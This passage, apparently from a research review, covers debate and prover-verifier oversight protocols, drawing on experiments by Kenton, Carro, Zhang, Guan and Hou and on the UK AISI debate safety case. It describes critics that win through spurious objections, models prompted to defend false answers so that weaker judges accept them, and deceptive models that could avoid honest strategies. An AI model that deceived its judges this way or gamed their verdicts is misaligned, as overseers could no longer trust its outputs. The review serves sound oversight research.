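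Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to say accurately whether Alice's solution was correct, but when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. In interactive proofs, this is a problem of completeness, since Bob could tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble finding an argument that the judge would accept. The rules contributed to this. In doubly-efficient debate, exposing one faulty step is enough to decide the outcome, but here the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. Even if Bob exposed a faulty step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge would have to solve the problem itself to find out.

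Other experiments gave conflicting results on how much the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues report that critics that did not train alongside Alice matched the baseline or did worse. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by generating many answers and criticisms and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the best criticisms added little. Selection can only pick from what a model already tends to write, while training can make rare behaviour common, including new ways of fooling the judge.

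A debate experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) shows why the judge's accuracy should be measured separately from the trained model's. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice, the model solving the problems, got better at mathematics while her critic learned to win debates against correct solutions by raising spurious objections. Training may still have rewarded Alice for solving problems correctly, since a correct solution can lose less often than a wrong one even when the critic wins most debates. But a developer couldn't rely on that judge's verdicts to tell which solutions were correct.

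To guard against spurious criticism, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model to find flaws in mathematical proofs and used another model to check whether those flaws were real. Without the second check, the critic can earn its reward by correctly predicting that a proof is bad while inventing the reason. The method resembles the judge checking only the gate that Bob points to. It works as long as the critic can find a real flaw and the flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

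### People, and questions beyond the judge

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can give, so experiments with human judges usually use prompted debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five such experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. The judges had no special expertise, and the researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

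The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. With a single consultant, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted votes among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These judges saw both statements and started close to chance, which makes the experiment more relevant than most. Their final accuracy was still low. The percentages for single judges fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. In a group of that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy on related questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to them. The judges also lacked facts they could have looked up, so part of their difficulty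 was again missing information.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could easily mislead them more often than it corrected them. The debater on the false side was a model trained to be truthful but instructed to defend a falsehood. Carro and colleagues had to require it to keep its position, because otherwise the two debaters might have ended up agreeing.

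Zhang and colleagues studied a person who questions a single prover and may make mistakes while checking the replies. Suppose a check done correctly misses a false claim with probability q, and the person does each check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every mistake lets the false claim pass, so it passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If an honest prover gives an adequate reply with probability at least a, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim more chances to fail.

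Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement is violated, even an error-free check will miss it 99% of the time. With c = 90%, the organiser needs 332 checks to get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But a good schedule is then guaranteed only about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of passing every check, even if every reply is adequate. It would be better to check every requirement once.

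Small checks work much better when each can expose an error anywhere in the answer. To check that the product of two matrices A and B is C, the verifier can pick a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume, without testing people, that a person multiplies the matrices correctly 93.8% of the time when doing it directly and makes far fewer mistakes in the smaller calculations. Five random checks would then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the direct calculation.

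Their experiments replaced the person with a second language model, the verifier, which questioned the prover freely instead of using checks with known error rates. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection from many fields. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

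| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
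| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Here the questions were too hard for the verifier, and questioning the prover didn't help. But the prover, Sonnet 4.6, answered more than four fifths of them incorrectly, so there was usually no honest proof for Haiku to accept. The stronger pair did much better on the same questions, but because both its prover and its verifier were stronger, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

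Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.6 the right answers on GPQA and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and had to stay convincing. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. These rates don't show that deception is less dangerous than error, because the honest mistakes occurred on questions that were hard for Sonnet and probably also for Haiku, while the deception test included all the easy ones. A model prompted to lie is also a weaker opponent than one trained against the same verifier.

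### What the debate safety case leaves to experiment

The safety case sketch by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sets out four claims a developer would have to establish before relying on debate: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means it is mostly honest, it stays honest after deployment, and the setting it works in can tolerate some errors.

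To link winning to honesty, UK AISI compares debate with a procedure M that debate is supposed to speed up. M would expand the whole debate, which exposes even an obfuscated argument as false. UK AISI's sketch requires a proof that debate's outputs match those of a slightly perturbed M. The perturbation is needed because training can't reach an exact equilibrium. The proof would only cover behaviour near equilibrium, so experiments have to establish whether training gets that close.

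Kenton and colleagues got some encouraging results when they had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, and the two did not keep cycling through strategies to counter each other. But these matches only compare strategies that training has found, so a strategy that neither player has tried could still beat them both.

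In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators on QuALITY questions using the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but the training did not come close to an equilibrium. They used models of one, three and eight billion parameters, with two larger commercial models in place of human judgment. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

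This evidence is too weak to support Guan and Hou's conclusion that there is a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and the labels from the larger models were noisy. If a prover can't split a claim sensibly, an estimator can't learn anything from it, whatever the incentives are. The estimator also received a true-or-false label for each subclaim, which it couldn't have with an obfuscated argument.

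The sketch also assumes that training explores enough strategies to find the honest ones. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, the rewards overcame the instruction and she ended up about as accurate as before. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might avoid trying honest strategies, leaving training with no honest behaviour to reward.

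Human input has to be good enough too, and splitting a task into small judgments doesn't guarantee that it will be. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each person judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Carro and colleagues' results with groups suggest that voting may help. But in groups of similar model judges, those that started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it than those that started with a wrong answer were to adopt the right one.

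UK AISI calls obfuscated arguments the primary way debate could fail to match M. None of the recent training experiments looked for them. Elasky and colleagues say the problem does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes an argument with a single rebuttal and specific differences in computing power. This reason is unconvincing, because Barnes and Christiano first found the problem in many-round debates between people. A better reason is that the tasks Elasky and colleagues used give the problem little opportunity to arise, because a critic can usually find the bug in a short program.

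Guan and Hou recommend testing debate on deep arguments with planted flaws, but only after training works on simpler ones. Factoring would make such a test possible with existing models. A developer can multiply two secret primes, ask debaters whether the product is prime, and reward them for winning. Because the developer knows which interval contains a factor and the debaters don't, the developer could easily see whether Alice discovers how to split the range and whether Bob learns to answer with a Miller–Rabin test instead of guessing. Debate would be harder to test in physics, law and software design, because the developer would have to plant a flaw that the debaters can't find and still be sure it is there.
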